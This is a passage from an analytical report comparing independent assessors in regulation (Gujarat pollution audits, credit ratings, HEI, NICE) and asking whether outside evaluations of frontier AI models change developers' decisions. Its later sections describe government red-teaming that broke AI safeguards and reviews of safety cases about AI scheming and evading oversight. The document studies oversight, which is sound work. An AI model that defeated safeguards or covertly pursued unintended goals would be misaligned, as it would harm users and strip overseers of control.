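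GAO was less sure about the reviewers' independence. The Corps hired contractors to choose the experts, and one contractor, Battelle, ran 46 of the 49 reviews. The contractors checked the experts for conflicts of interest, but nobody at the Corps checked the contractors' statements that they had no conflicts of their own on a particular project. The National Academy of Sciences ran only one review, after which officials decided its process was too slow and expensive for individual projects.

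Congress kept the system but narrowed it. In 2014, it raised the cost at which a project normally requires review from $45 million to $200 million, though a state governor can still demand a review of a cheaper project, according to the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* title. An amendment in January 2025 removed the requirement's time limit. The Corps must publish a panel's report within a week of receiving it and answer its recommendations in writing. But the Corps still decides when to hold the review, and if the panel misses its deadline, the study goes ahead without the panel.

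An earlier internal review had been stricter. From 1902, a board of the Corps's own staff reviewed thousands of proposed projects and recommended against more than half. Congress abolished the board in 1992, amid concern that it duplicated other internal reviews, and the Upper Mississippi study began soon afterwards. The board may have seen weaker proposals than today's experts do, but its record is still a reason not to assume that outsiders will always be stricter than insiders.

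### Analysts who answer to someone else

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is more independent of the people whose plans it assesses. The leaders of the two houses of Congress appoint its director, so the president can't dismiss the person who estimates the cost of the president's proposals. The CBO estimates how most bills approved by committees would affect the federal budget, and publishes the results. It can't block a bill and doesn't recommend how to vote, but its estimates come out before the final vote, and opponents of a bill will quote them. In 2017 it estimated that a Republican bill to replace the Affordable Care Act would leave 24 million more people without health insurance after ten years. The House passed a revised version, but the effort failed in the Senate.

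The Dutch equivalent, the CPB, goes further and estimates how parties' election manifestos would affect public finances, incomes and employment. It is formally part of the economics ministry, so its independence depends more on law and custom than on its place in government. Parties have been able to submit their plans since 1986. The CPB uses the same model and baseline for every party that takes part, so a party can't make its tax cut look free by assuming faster growth than its rivals do.

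Taking part is voluntary, however, and Geert Wilders's Freedom Party won the most seats in 2023 without submitting its manifesto. Critics also complain that parties design policies to score well in the CPB's model. If the model counts the cost of smaller classes but not what children learn in them, a party will be tempted to leave class sizes as they are. A common method prevents parties from choosing convenient assumptions, but it gives its designers a good deal of influence over what parties propose.

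Independent analysts can keep their jobs and still lose that influence. In June 2025 the CBO estimated that the Senate's tax and spending bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years. This estimate compared the bill with existing law, under which many of the 2017 tax cuts were about to expire. Senate Republicans preferred a baseline in which those tax cuts continued, so extending them cost nothing, and on that baseline the same bill reduced deficits by about $0.5 trillion. They used the second figure to satisfy the Senate's budget rules. The CBO published both estimates, so anyone could see that changing the baseline made a difference of nearly $4 trillion, but it couldn't decide which estimate the Senate used.

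### Leaving the benefits out

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a similar change to its own method in January 2026. For decades it had put a dollar value on the illness and early deaths that its rules would prevent by reducing ozone and fine particles small enough to enter the bloodstream. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) records that the agency announced on 12 January, in its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, that it would stop doing so. According to an internal email described in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the change would apply to every proposal from the agency's air office.

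The newspaper's headline is exaggerated. The EPA says it will still estimate changes in emissions and consider their effects on health, and will return to dollar values once it has enough confidence in the modelling. "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering", a spokesperson told ABC News (2026). The agency said it stopped using dollar values because its old figures gave a false sense of precision. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes this and defends the peer-reviewed methods behind the figures.

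The EPA is right that the benefits are uncertain. In 2007 the White House budget office put the yearly benefits of a decade of major federal rules at between $99 billion and $484 billion, and air pollution rules accounted for about half. But the usual response is to publish a range. Suppose a rule costs industry $130 million a year and prevents between 20 and 60 early deaths. At $13 million a death, the benefits are between $260 million and $780 million, so the rule passes even at the low end. Without dollar values for the benefits, the analysis lists a $130 million cost and the tons of pollution avoided, and a reader who looks only at the money will think the rule fails. The EPA could at least have reported the break-even point, which in this example is ten deaths prevented a year.

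The change also makes it easier to justify repealing a rule, because the analysis puts a dollar value on industry's savings but not on the extra deaths. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated in November that repealing standards for cars and power plants would lose about $780 billion in benefits from cleaner air, on top of the climate benefits.

Nobody outside the administration had to approve the new method. OIRA could have objected, but it answers to the same president as the EPA. The courts require the EPA to consider both costs and benefits. But Jeff Holmstead, who ran the agency's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that no legally enforceable rule requires it to do so in any particular way, according to his law firm, Bracewell (2026). Economists elsewhere can still calculate the dollar values the EPA left out, because the research on air pollution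 and health is public.

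## What made outside assessors credible in other fields

The experts who reviewed the Army Corps's studies were mostly independent, but Corps officials knew of no outcome that the reviews had changed. Assessors need to be both truthful and influential, and single cases rarely show what makes them so. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

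### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures air and water pollution three times a year and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

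Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 factories, put a random half under new rules for two years, and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
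- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in chimney smoke, they reported that 93% of factories complied, while the engineers found that 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

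The new rules cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come merely from attracting better auditors.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Gujarat's regulator tended to save its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for readings many times the limit, so factories only slightly above it risked little from an honest audit. The average reduction also depends on a few very dirty factories, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations.

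Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each part depended on the others. A well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor the factory had chosen could still profit from a reputation for leniency.

The evidence is weaker for two parts of the reform, pay for accuracy and re-checks by engineers. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the comparison group, but something else might have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after engineers had recently re-checked one of their factories. The experiment doesn't isolate the effects of random assignment or the central fund, the two parts that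 reformers most often want to copy.

The researchers put the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, although they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors.

### Ratings that the seller paid for

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies worked under something like Gujarat's old rules, in that the issuer (the company selling a security) chose the agency and paid for the rating. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and divided them into slices, or tranches, with different levels of risk. An agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's (S&P) then rated how likely each tranche was to repay investors. In 2007 and 2008 the agencies downgraded more than 11,000 securities that had carried the top rating, AAA.

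Issuers could get preliminary opinions from several agencies before deciding which ratings to buy. WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire* reports that Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, put much of the blame on this "rating shopping" and on the conflict of interest in letting issuers pay.

An issuer that shops among rating agencies can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have an even chance, independently, of being too generous or too harsh. If the issuer publishes only the most favourable opinion, that opinion will be too generous seven times out of eight. NBER's *The Credit Rating Crisis* explains that the danger is greatest with complicated securities, because the public has little information to check the rating against. The public has even less information for checking an assessment of an unreleased AI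 model.

In *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded later, which is what ratings shopping would produce. But more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, which left less room for shopping, so it probably explains only part of the collapse. The agencies' models also badly underestimated how many mortgages would default together, a mistake that an honest agency could make.

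Duflo and colleagues cite research on a rating agency where one team rated new securities and another monitored existing ratings. The monitoring team, which was less involved in winning clients, made more accurate judgements, and the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers' shopping for ratings inflated them but doubts that ending issuers' payments would be enough to make ratings accurate. The Gujarat experiment gives some support to both points. Its auditors no longer depended on the factories for their fees, but they also faced re-checks and eventually earned more for accuracy. Assessors who are independent of a company may still lack an incentive to work hard.

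### A disputed study of air pollution

In the 1970s American car makers and the EPA produced rival research on exhaust fumes, and neither trusted the other's. In 1980 they set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to do research that both could accept. They have shared its core costs ever since. Both sides must agree to the members of its board, and no current employee of a sponsor can be one, according to *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*, the institute president's testimony to Congress (Greenbaum, 2012).

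Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) can suggest topics, but they have no say in which studies it selects or how it reviews them. One committee chooses the research, and another that had no part in the work reviews the results. HEI publishes everything, including studies that find no effect. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) explains that HEI takes no positions on policy because its board fears that people would read later findings as a defence of earlier positions.

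Harvard's Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults in the United States for 14 to 16 years and found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA used it, along with a larger study by the American Cancer Society, to justify new limits on fine particles. Industry and members of Congress wanted the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. In 1997, Harvard and the Cancer Society asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis.

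The Health Effects Institute's (HEI) *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how HEI organized the reanalysis. HEI appointed an expert panel to oversee it, including Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, who had both published criticism of the evidence. Thirteen teams applied to do the work. The panel considered each team's ties to the original researchers and any advocacy for or against the new limits, then recommended a Canadian team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Krewski's team received the original data under a written agreement and kept them in a secure computing facility. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments on the results, but took no part in the reanalysis.

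Krewski's team audited a sample of the records, repeated the calculations and found a 28% increase in deaths, close to Harvard's 26%. For the Cancer Society study, it found 18% instead of 17%. The link between particles and deaths remained when the team tried other methods, but it was weaker when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide or for similarities between neighbouring cities. The link was stronger among people who had not finished high school, a difference that a single average for the whole population would not have shown.

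HEI's report came out in July 2000, three years after the EPA had issued its limits, so it could inform only the next review of them. It also didn't end the political argument. Harvard Magazine (2018) reports that Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, had revived the complaint about "secret science", although other Harvard-affiliated researchers had by then supported the study's main conclusion with Medicare data. Still, both sides continue to support HEI, whose *Annual Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges sponsors in government and industry.

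### Rebuilding drug companies' sums

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service on which new drugs are worth their price. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer time in poorer health. If a drug costs £20,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and gives each patient half a QALY more, it costs £40,000 per QALY gained.

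When NICE evaluates a drug, the manufacturer submits its evidence and a working economic model. An independent academic group checks for mistakes and recalculates the results under other assumptions. A committee then makes a recommendation. *NICE and Fair*, a history of the institute's methods, distinguishes the academics' assessment, which is mainly technical, from the committee's appraisal, which also considers social and ethical questions. In 2004 NICE introduced a standard method for the calculations, called the reference case, which gives companies less freedom to choose a method that favours their product.

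*The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus, 2017) examined 100 appraisals from 2009 to 2014. The academic review groups had recalculated the company's results in 93 of them, an average of eight or nine times each. They corrected unmistakable errors in about a third of the 93, but much more often questioned matters of judgement.

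Judgements could affect an estimate far more than errors. For the lung cancer drug pemetrexed, the company estimated a cost of £33,732 per QALY. Correcting an arithmetical mistake raised this by only £85, while all the academics' changes together raised it by £13,507, or 40%.

The gap was larger for rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents strokes. The company's figure was £18,883 per QALY, and the academics' estimates went as high as £62,568. After further work by the company, the committee settled on a range of £2,870 to £29,500 and judged the drug good value. The academics had shown how much the result depended on the company's assumptions, though they had not proved that the drug was poor value.

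Company estimates also tend to be lower on average than academics' estimates. In 25 of 54 comparisons from NICE's early years, the company's cost per QALY was below the academics'. Companies typically assumed that the rival treatment was less effective, and their own less expensive, than the academics did. A developer could similarly make a new AI model look better by underestimating what users can already do with the old one.

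Canada has a similar system. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* covers 73 uses of cancer drugs. Companies' estimates averaged about $134,000 per QALY, while the reviewers' low estimates averaged $166,000 and their high ones $365,000. In 52 cases the company's estimate was below the reviewers' low one. Nobody can observe the true cost per QALY, so the reviewers may sometimes be too pessimistic, but random error alone would not make so many of the companies' estimates lower than the reviewers'.

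NICE's committees use the academics' work. Carroll and colleagues found that it clearly influenced 72% of the draft recommendations they could assess and 47% of the final ones. Only 14 of 81 drafts were favourable, compared with 72 of the 100 final decisions. Companies often supplied better analyses or cut their prices between the draft and the final decision. In 23 cases a company offered a discount scheme after the draft, and 15 of those drugs then got a better recommendation. The researchers belonged to some of the groups whose influence they were measuring, although neither of the two teams that collected the data assessed its own reports.

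### Extra weight for severe illness

NICE also states publicly whose gains should count for more. Since 2022 it has multiplied the QALYs from treatments for severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. The multiplier depends on how much healthy life patients lose under existing treatment, compared with people of the same age and sex who don't have the disease.

| Multiplier | QALYs lost | Share of remaining QALYs lost |
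|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 12 | Less than 85% |
| 1.2 | 12 to just under 18 | 85% to just under 95% |
| 1.7 | 18 or more | 95% or more |

If the two measures give different multipliers, NICE uses the higher one. Suppose patients would normally have 20 QALYs ahead of them but can expect only 2 with existing treatment. They lose 18, so the multiplier is 1.7, and NICE treats a drug costing £45,000 per QALY as if it cost about £26,500.

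This rule ignores patients' incomes, so a paralysed surgeon counts as much as a paralysed cleaner of the same age. It also applies to every company, and NICE sets it before seeing their results. The academics don't choose the multiplier or decide how much a QALY is worth. For many years NICE usually accepted drugs costing up to £20,000–£30,000 per QALY, and in December 2025 the government announced an increase to £25,000–£35,000 as part of a trade deal with the United States. The academics could keep estimating costs and benefits in the same way after that change.

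### Which features mattered

| | Gujarat's new rules | Rating agencies before 2008 | HEI's reanalysis | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor | Researchers, at random | The issuer | HEI's board, on its panel's advice | Public bodies, from academic groups under contract |
| Who paid | A central fund | The issuer | The EPA and industry | Mainly the public |
| Access to raw data | Auditors took their own samples | Mostly information from the issuer | All the original data, in confidence | The company's working model, but seldom individual patients' records |
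| Right to publish | Auditors reported to the regulator | Issuers could drop opinions they disliked | HEI published the full results | NICE publishes the assessment without confidential data |
| Re-checking | Engineers repeated 20% of readings | Agencies monitored their own ratings | A separate panel reviewed the work | Companies and others comment on the draft |
| Duty to respond | None in the new rules | None | None specific to the reanalysis | The committee must explain its recommendation |

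Only the Gujarat experiment provides strong causal evidence, and only for the combined effect of independent selection, independent payment and re-checking. The evidence on rating agencies points the same way but is less conclusive, because issuers did not choose agencies at random and the housing market collapsed at the same time.

The case for access to raw data, publication and a duty to respond depends on examples such as HEI and NICE, which people remember because they lasted. Other institutes may have had equally careful rules and still failed to earn anyone's trust.

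A duty to respond seems to do little by itself. The Army Corps had to answer its reviewers in writing, with little apparent effect on its plans. NICE's academics report before the committee decides, and the committee doesn't work for the company. Those differences probably matter more than the written reply.

### What would work for AI developers

Independent selection would be possible even with few assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model in depth. If a public body drew one of three qualified assessors at random, a developer would often get the same one again, and the assessor would know it. But the developer could no longer dismiss an assessor for being strict. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. An assessor of frontier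 models could have a fixed two-year term that the developer could not end.

Shopping for a favorable review is easier to prevent. A developer could register every outside review before it began and pay the full fee in advance, as New York's attorney general got rating agencies to require in 2008. If the developer commissioned three reviews and published one, readers would at least know about the other two.

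The money could come from a compulsory levy on developers, paid into a fund they don't control. Copying HEI's joint funding would be riskier. HEI benefits from having sponsors who want different answers, since the EPA regulates the car makers. A government that wants its country to win a race in AI may be as keen on a quick release as the developer, in which case their contributions would not balance each other.

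Re-checking suits some of the work well. Pollution changes from day to day, but a developer can preserve an exact copy of a model, so a second assessor could repeat the same attacks on the same safeguards. A larger share of the work would have to be re-checked than in Gujarat, though. An audit team there could make up to 45 visits a year, each with a 20% chance of a re-check, so it could hardly expect to avoid one. At the same rate, an assessor who wrote four quarterly reports would have a 41% chance of avoiding a re-check all year.

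Paying assessors for accuracy would work for the results of such tests but not for a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low, because nobody can measure that risk afterwards. Paying two assessors to agree instead would encourage each to guess what the other would say.

HEI's handling of confidential data is a good model for giving assessors access, but a poorer one for publishing what they find. Krewski's team could hide the participants' names and still publish its methods and results, because readers didn't need the names to follow the argument. At an AI company, the confidential information is often the evidence itself, as with METR's redacted findings on the pace of Anthropic's research. A second assessor with full access could partly make up for this, as HEI's separate review panel did for people who couldn't see the health records.

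Both models are slow for an industry that moves as fast as AI, but some of HEI's delay was avoidable. Almost a year passed between Harvard's request and the signing of the access agreement. When HEI funds research itself, the contract gives it a right to the underlying data from the start. AI developers could agree to similar terms before anyone disputes a result.

*Clinical similarity in cost-comparison evaluations* describes NICE's simpler procedure for drugs that are likely to work at least as well as an existing treatment and cost no more. An equivalent for small updates to AI models would save time, but somebody would first have to test whether the update was similar to the existing model. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra even though its version number suggested a small update.

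NICE's greatest advantage, which no AI assessor has, is that a drug company loses most of its English market if it refuses to cooperate. If a company doesn't submit evidence or withdraws it, NICE ends the appraisal without recommending the drug, and the health service will not routinely pay for it. *NICE decision-making ICER threshold analysis* (2025), from the British drug industry's trade association, the ABPI, counted 118 of these terminated appraisals among 718 since 2010. In most places, an AI developer that turns an assessor away can still release its model.

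## Whether outside reviews of AI models change decisions

A developer that allows an outside review can still ignore its findings. The Harvard Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, looked for public evidence of how often AI companies respond to such findings.

### Counting companies' responses

Casper and his co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed the findings in several steps.

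| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with no qualifying public response | 154 |

Each of the 211 findings had to describe a credible hazard of a kind that developers' own safety frameworks recognise. The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance. A company's response qualified if it was specific and proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to announce it publicly and explicitly credit the finding. By this definition, companies responded to only 25 of the 179 significant findings, and 86% had no qualifying response.

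The researchers also looked for effects on public policy and found them for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The study's main limit is that it doesn't count private or uncredited fixes. If academics find a flaw in one model and the developer trains its next model to resist the attack but doesn't mention them, the study records the finding as unanswered. Private fixes are probably common. The UK AI Security Institute shares the problems it finds with the companies, and one of its researchers said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "they try to fix it, report something back to us". If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have acted on 57% of the significant findings instead of 14%.

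The study also leaves out findings that assessors never published, which companies may feel less pressure to act on. Companies had less than four months to respond to findings published in August 2026 before the study appeared in November.

The 86% figure is therefore weak evidence that companies leave dangerous flaws in place, but much better evidence that the public usually can't tell whether they do.

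### Repairs to safeguards

Government testing has produced the clearest changes. In May 2025 the UK institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers had access to unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. They met OpenAI's staff about once a week through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5.

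The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed its products, its enforcement and the training of its filters, and the institute attacked again. Towards the end, finding an attack that beat the whole system required sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

Anthropic gave the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, early versions of the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found flaws before and after release. One attack exposed a weakness so general that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

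The companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose which findings to describe. OpenAI lists the kinds of repair it made but doesn't match each one to a report, so a reader can't tell how many of the dozen or so vulnerabilities it fixed. Neither company says that the testing delayed or cancelled a launch. The testers made the products safer, but there is no sign that they affected the decision to release them.

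Safeguards have improved since, though not necessarily because of outside testing. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

A company may also respond publicly to a finding without anyone outside knowing whether the response worked. The institute took six hours to develop an attack on GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

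### Changes to the argument

Some reviewers examine a developer's reasoning instead of attacking its safeguards. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests were too easy to measure the model's abilities, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

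The most important question in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic would therefore have recorded the same result whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at zero.

Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR thought the follow-up could push answers towards lower risk. It also learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

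METR also found a gap in the argument. AI that can't fully automate research might still run all the experiments while people choose the overall direction, which could speed up AI progress enormously.

METR dropped two objections from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey. That correction would change the wording of the report, but not the risk rating or the availability of the model. Anthropic raised its rating for automated research in August, but by then AI had also made its research significantly faster, so METR's criticism may not have been the reason.

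A safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro received a more critical review. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause such harm, and its tests suggested that Gemini did not have both.

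*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) disputed the first step, which assumes that ordinary oversight would catch any disastrous change that nobody had expertly concealed. Two accidents undermine that assumption. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing code that malfunctioned for 45 minutes. Because both were accidents, they don't show that a scheming model could do the same.

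The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. They pointed out that the safety case never defined "severe harm". The safety case also did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

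Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they judged Google DeepMind's safety case by the standards appropriate to a deployment decision. Those standards may have been too strict, because Google DeepMind may have intended the safety case only as research. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the safety case had influenced the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in the main text of their paper they report no change that Google DeepMind made in response to their review.

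### An order to stop

An outside finding interrupted a release in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version for selected cyber defenders that has fewer safeguards. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

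Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and CAISI tested it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The administration approved a broad launch after more testing and meetings, according to an Axios report cited in *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

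Congress has not required licences for frontier models, but export controls had much the same effect for almost three weeks. The merits of the order are less clear. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws. If so, the model added little risk, while customers lost access to it and the new filter now blocks more programming requests that are harmless. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, so an independent estimate of both the risk and the lost benefits would have been useful.

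### Access, time and the duty to respond

Too little access was the main obstacle for the team that reviewed Gemini's safety case. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond clarifying the main claim at the start and inviting comments on a draft at the end. They spent some of their time identifying hazards and describing the system, work the company may already have done privately. With closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information.

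METR's access mattered because nobody could have discovered the missing survey answer from the published report. But few outsiders get that much access. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards for frontier models and found that 68% were internal. Developers also help fund some of the outside evaluators.

Time was a problem even for reviewers with good access. METR received Anthropic's private evidence on 6 March, when Opus 4.6 was already public, and finished its review on 27 April. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly because people had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. A reviewer working before the release would not have had that record of use, and METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

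Reviewing Gemini's safety case took six people about a day a week for three months, and that was only the first round of a possible exchange with the company. Developers often want answers much sooner, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the turnaround times they demand as "razor-thin".

Hurried testers can also reach the wrong answer. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent but at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. Further work showed that they could, and OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of hearing about the attack. But customers were already using the product when CAISI tested it.

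The UK institute had more time with OpenAI's biological safeguards because it tested them while OpenAI was still building them and did not tie the work to a single launch. Starting early is probably more realistic than asking a company to leave a finished model unused for three months, and it is safer than a deadline that favours the developer. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses a proposed US framework with such a deadline. Evaluation by CAISI would be compulsory but could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI was late.

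The third obstacle is that developers have no duty to respond to reviewers, as the case of GPT-5.5 shows. The UK institute found a serious flaw and OpenAI tried to repair it, but the institute had no power to make OpenAI wait until the institute had checked the repair. Google DeepMind likewise had no obligation to answer Barrett and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority", so reviewers may not even know who should answer them.

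The Belfer Center study compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The Army Corps's written replies to its reviewers suggest that verification may matter more than the response.

### Reviews of benefits

None of these reviews examined a developer's claims about benefits or its verdict that the benefits outweigh the risks. METR's other work for developers has also been about risk. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and its March 2026 review of a similar report on Opus 4.6 were both about sabotage. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A less prominent review may have looked at benefits.

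CAISI tested the strength of the safeguards for Fable 5, but Anthropic mentions no outside estimate of how much useful work the model's new filter prevents.

METR's method could be adapted to review claims about benefits. METR selected five claims from Anthropic's section on automated research and judged whether the reasoning was sound, whether Anthropic had given enough information, and whether METR agreed. An economist could do the same with the February claim that more than 10,000 scientists had used Anthropic's research tools. Usage records could confirm the number, but the economist might still object that it doesn't show what those scientists would have achieved with another company's model. The economist could also check whether the verdict followed from the estimates, without deciding how much risk the public should accept.

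### Evidence that a review worked

A shared log of findings would remove much of the doubt about the 86%. The assessor would enter each finding, with its date and severity, before the developer responded, so that nobody could later omit unanswered findings. The developer would add what it had changed and when, and the assessor would test the repair and record the result. The details of an attack could stay secret, because readers would need only its severity, the dates and the outcome. For GPT-5.5, the log would contain a serious flaw, several updates and no verified repair.

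The log should also accept findings from people the developer didn't invite. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, argues that independent researchers have a wider range of expertise than a company's own evaluators and can respond quickly to new problems.

A dated repair still doesn't prove that a review changed a decision, because the developer might have made the same repair anyway. To find out, the developer could give the assessor its planned release date, safeguards and risk ratings before the review began. If those plans never changed over many reviews, how often the assessors' warnings proved right would show whether the developer was ignoring good advice or was right to keep its plans.

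An experiment like the one in Gujarat would provide stronger evidence. A public body could randomly choose which minor updates received a full outside review, then compare how often safeguards later failed in the two groups. If reviews cut the share of updates with a failure from 30% to 15%, researchers would need about 240 updates to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single developer might take years to release that many, so several developers would have to take part.
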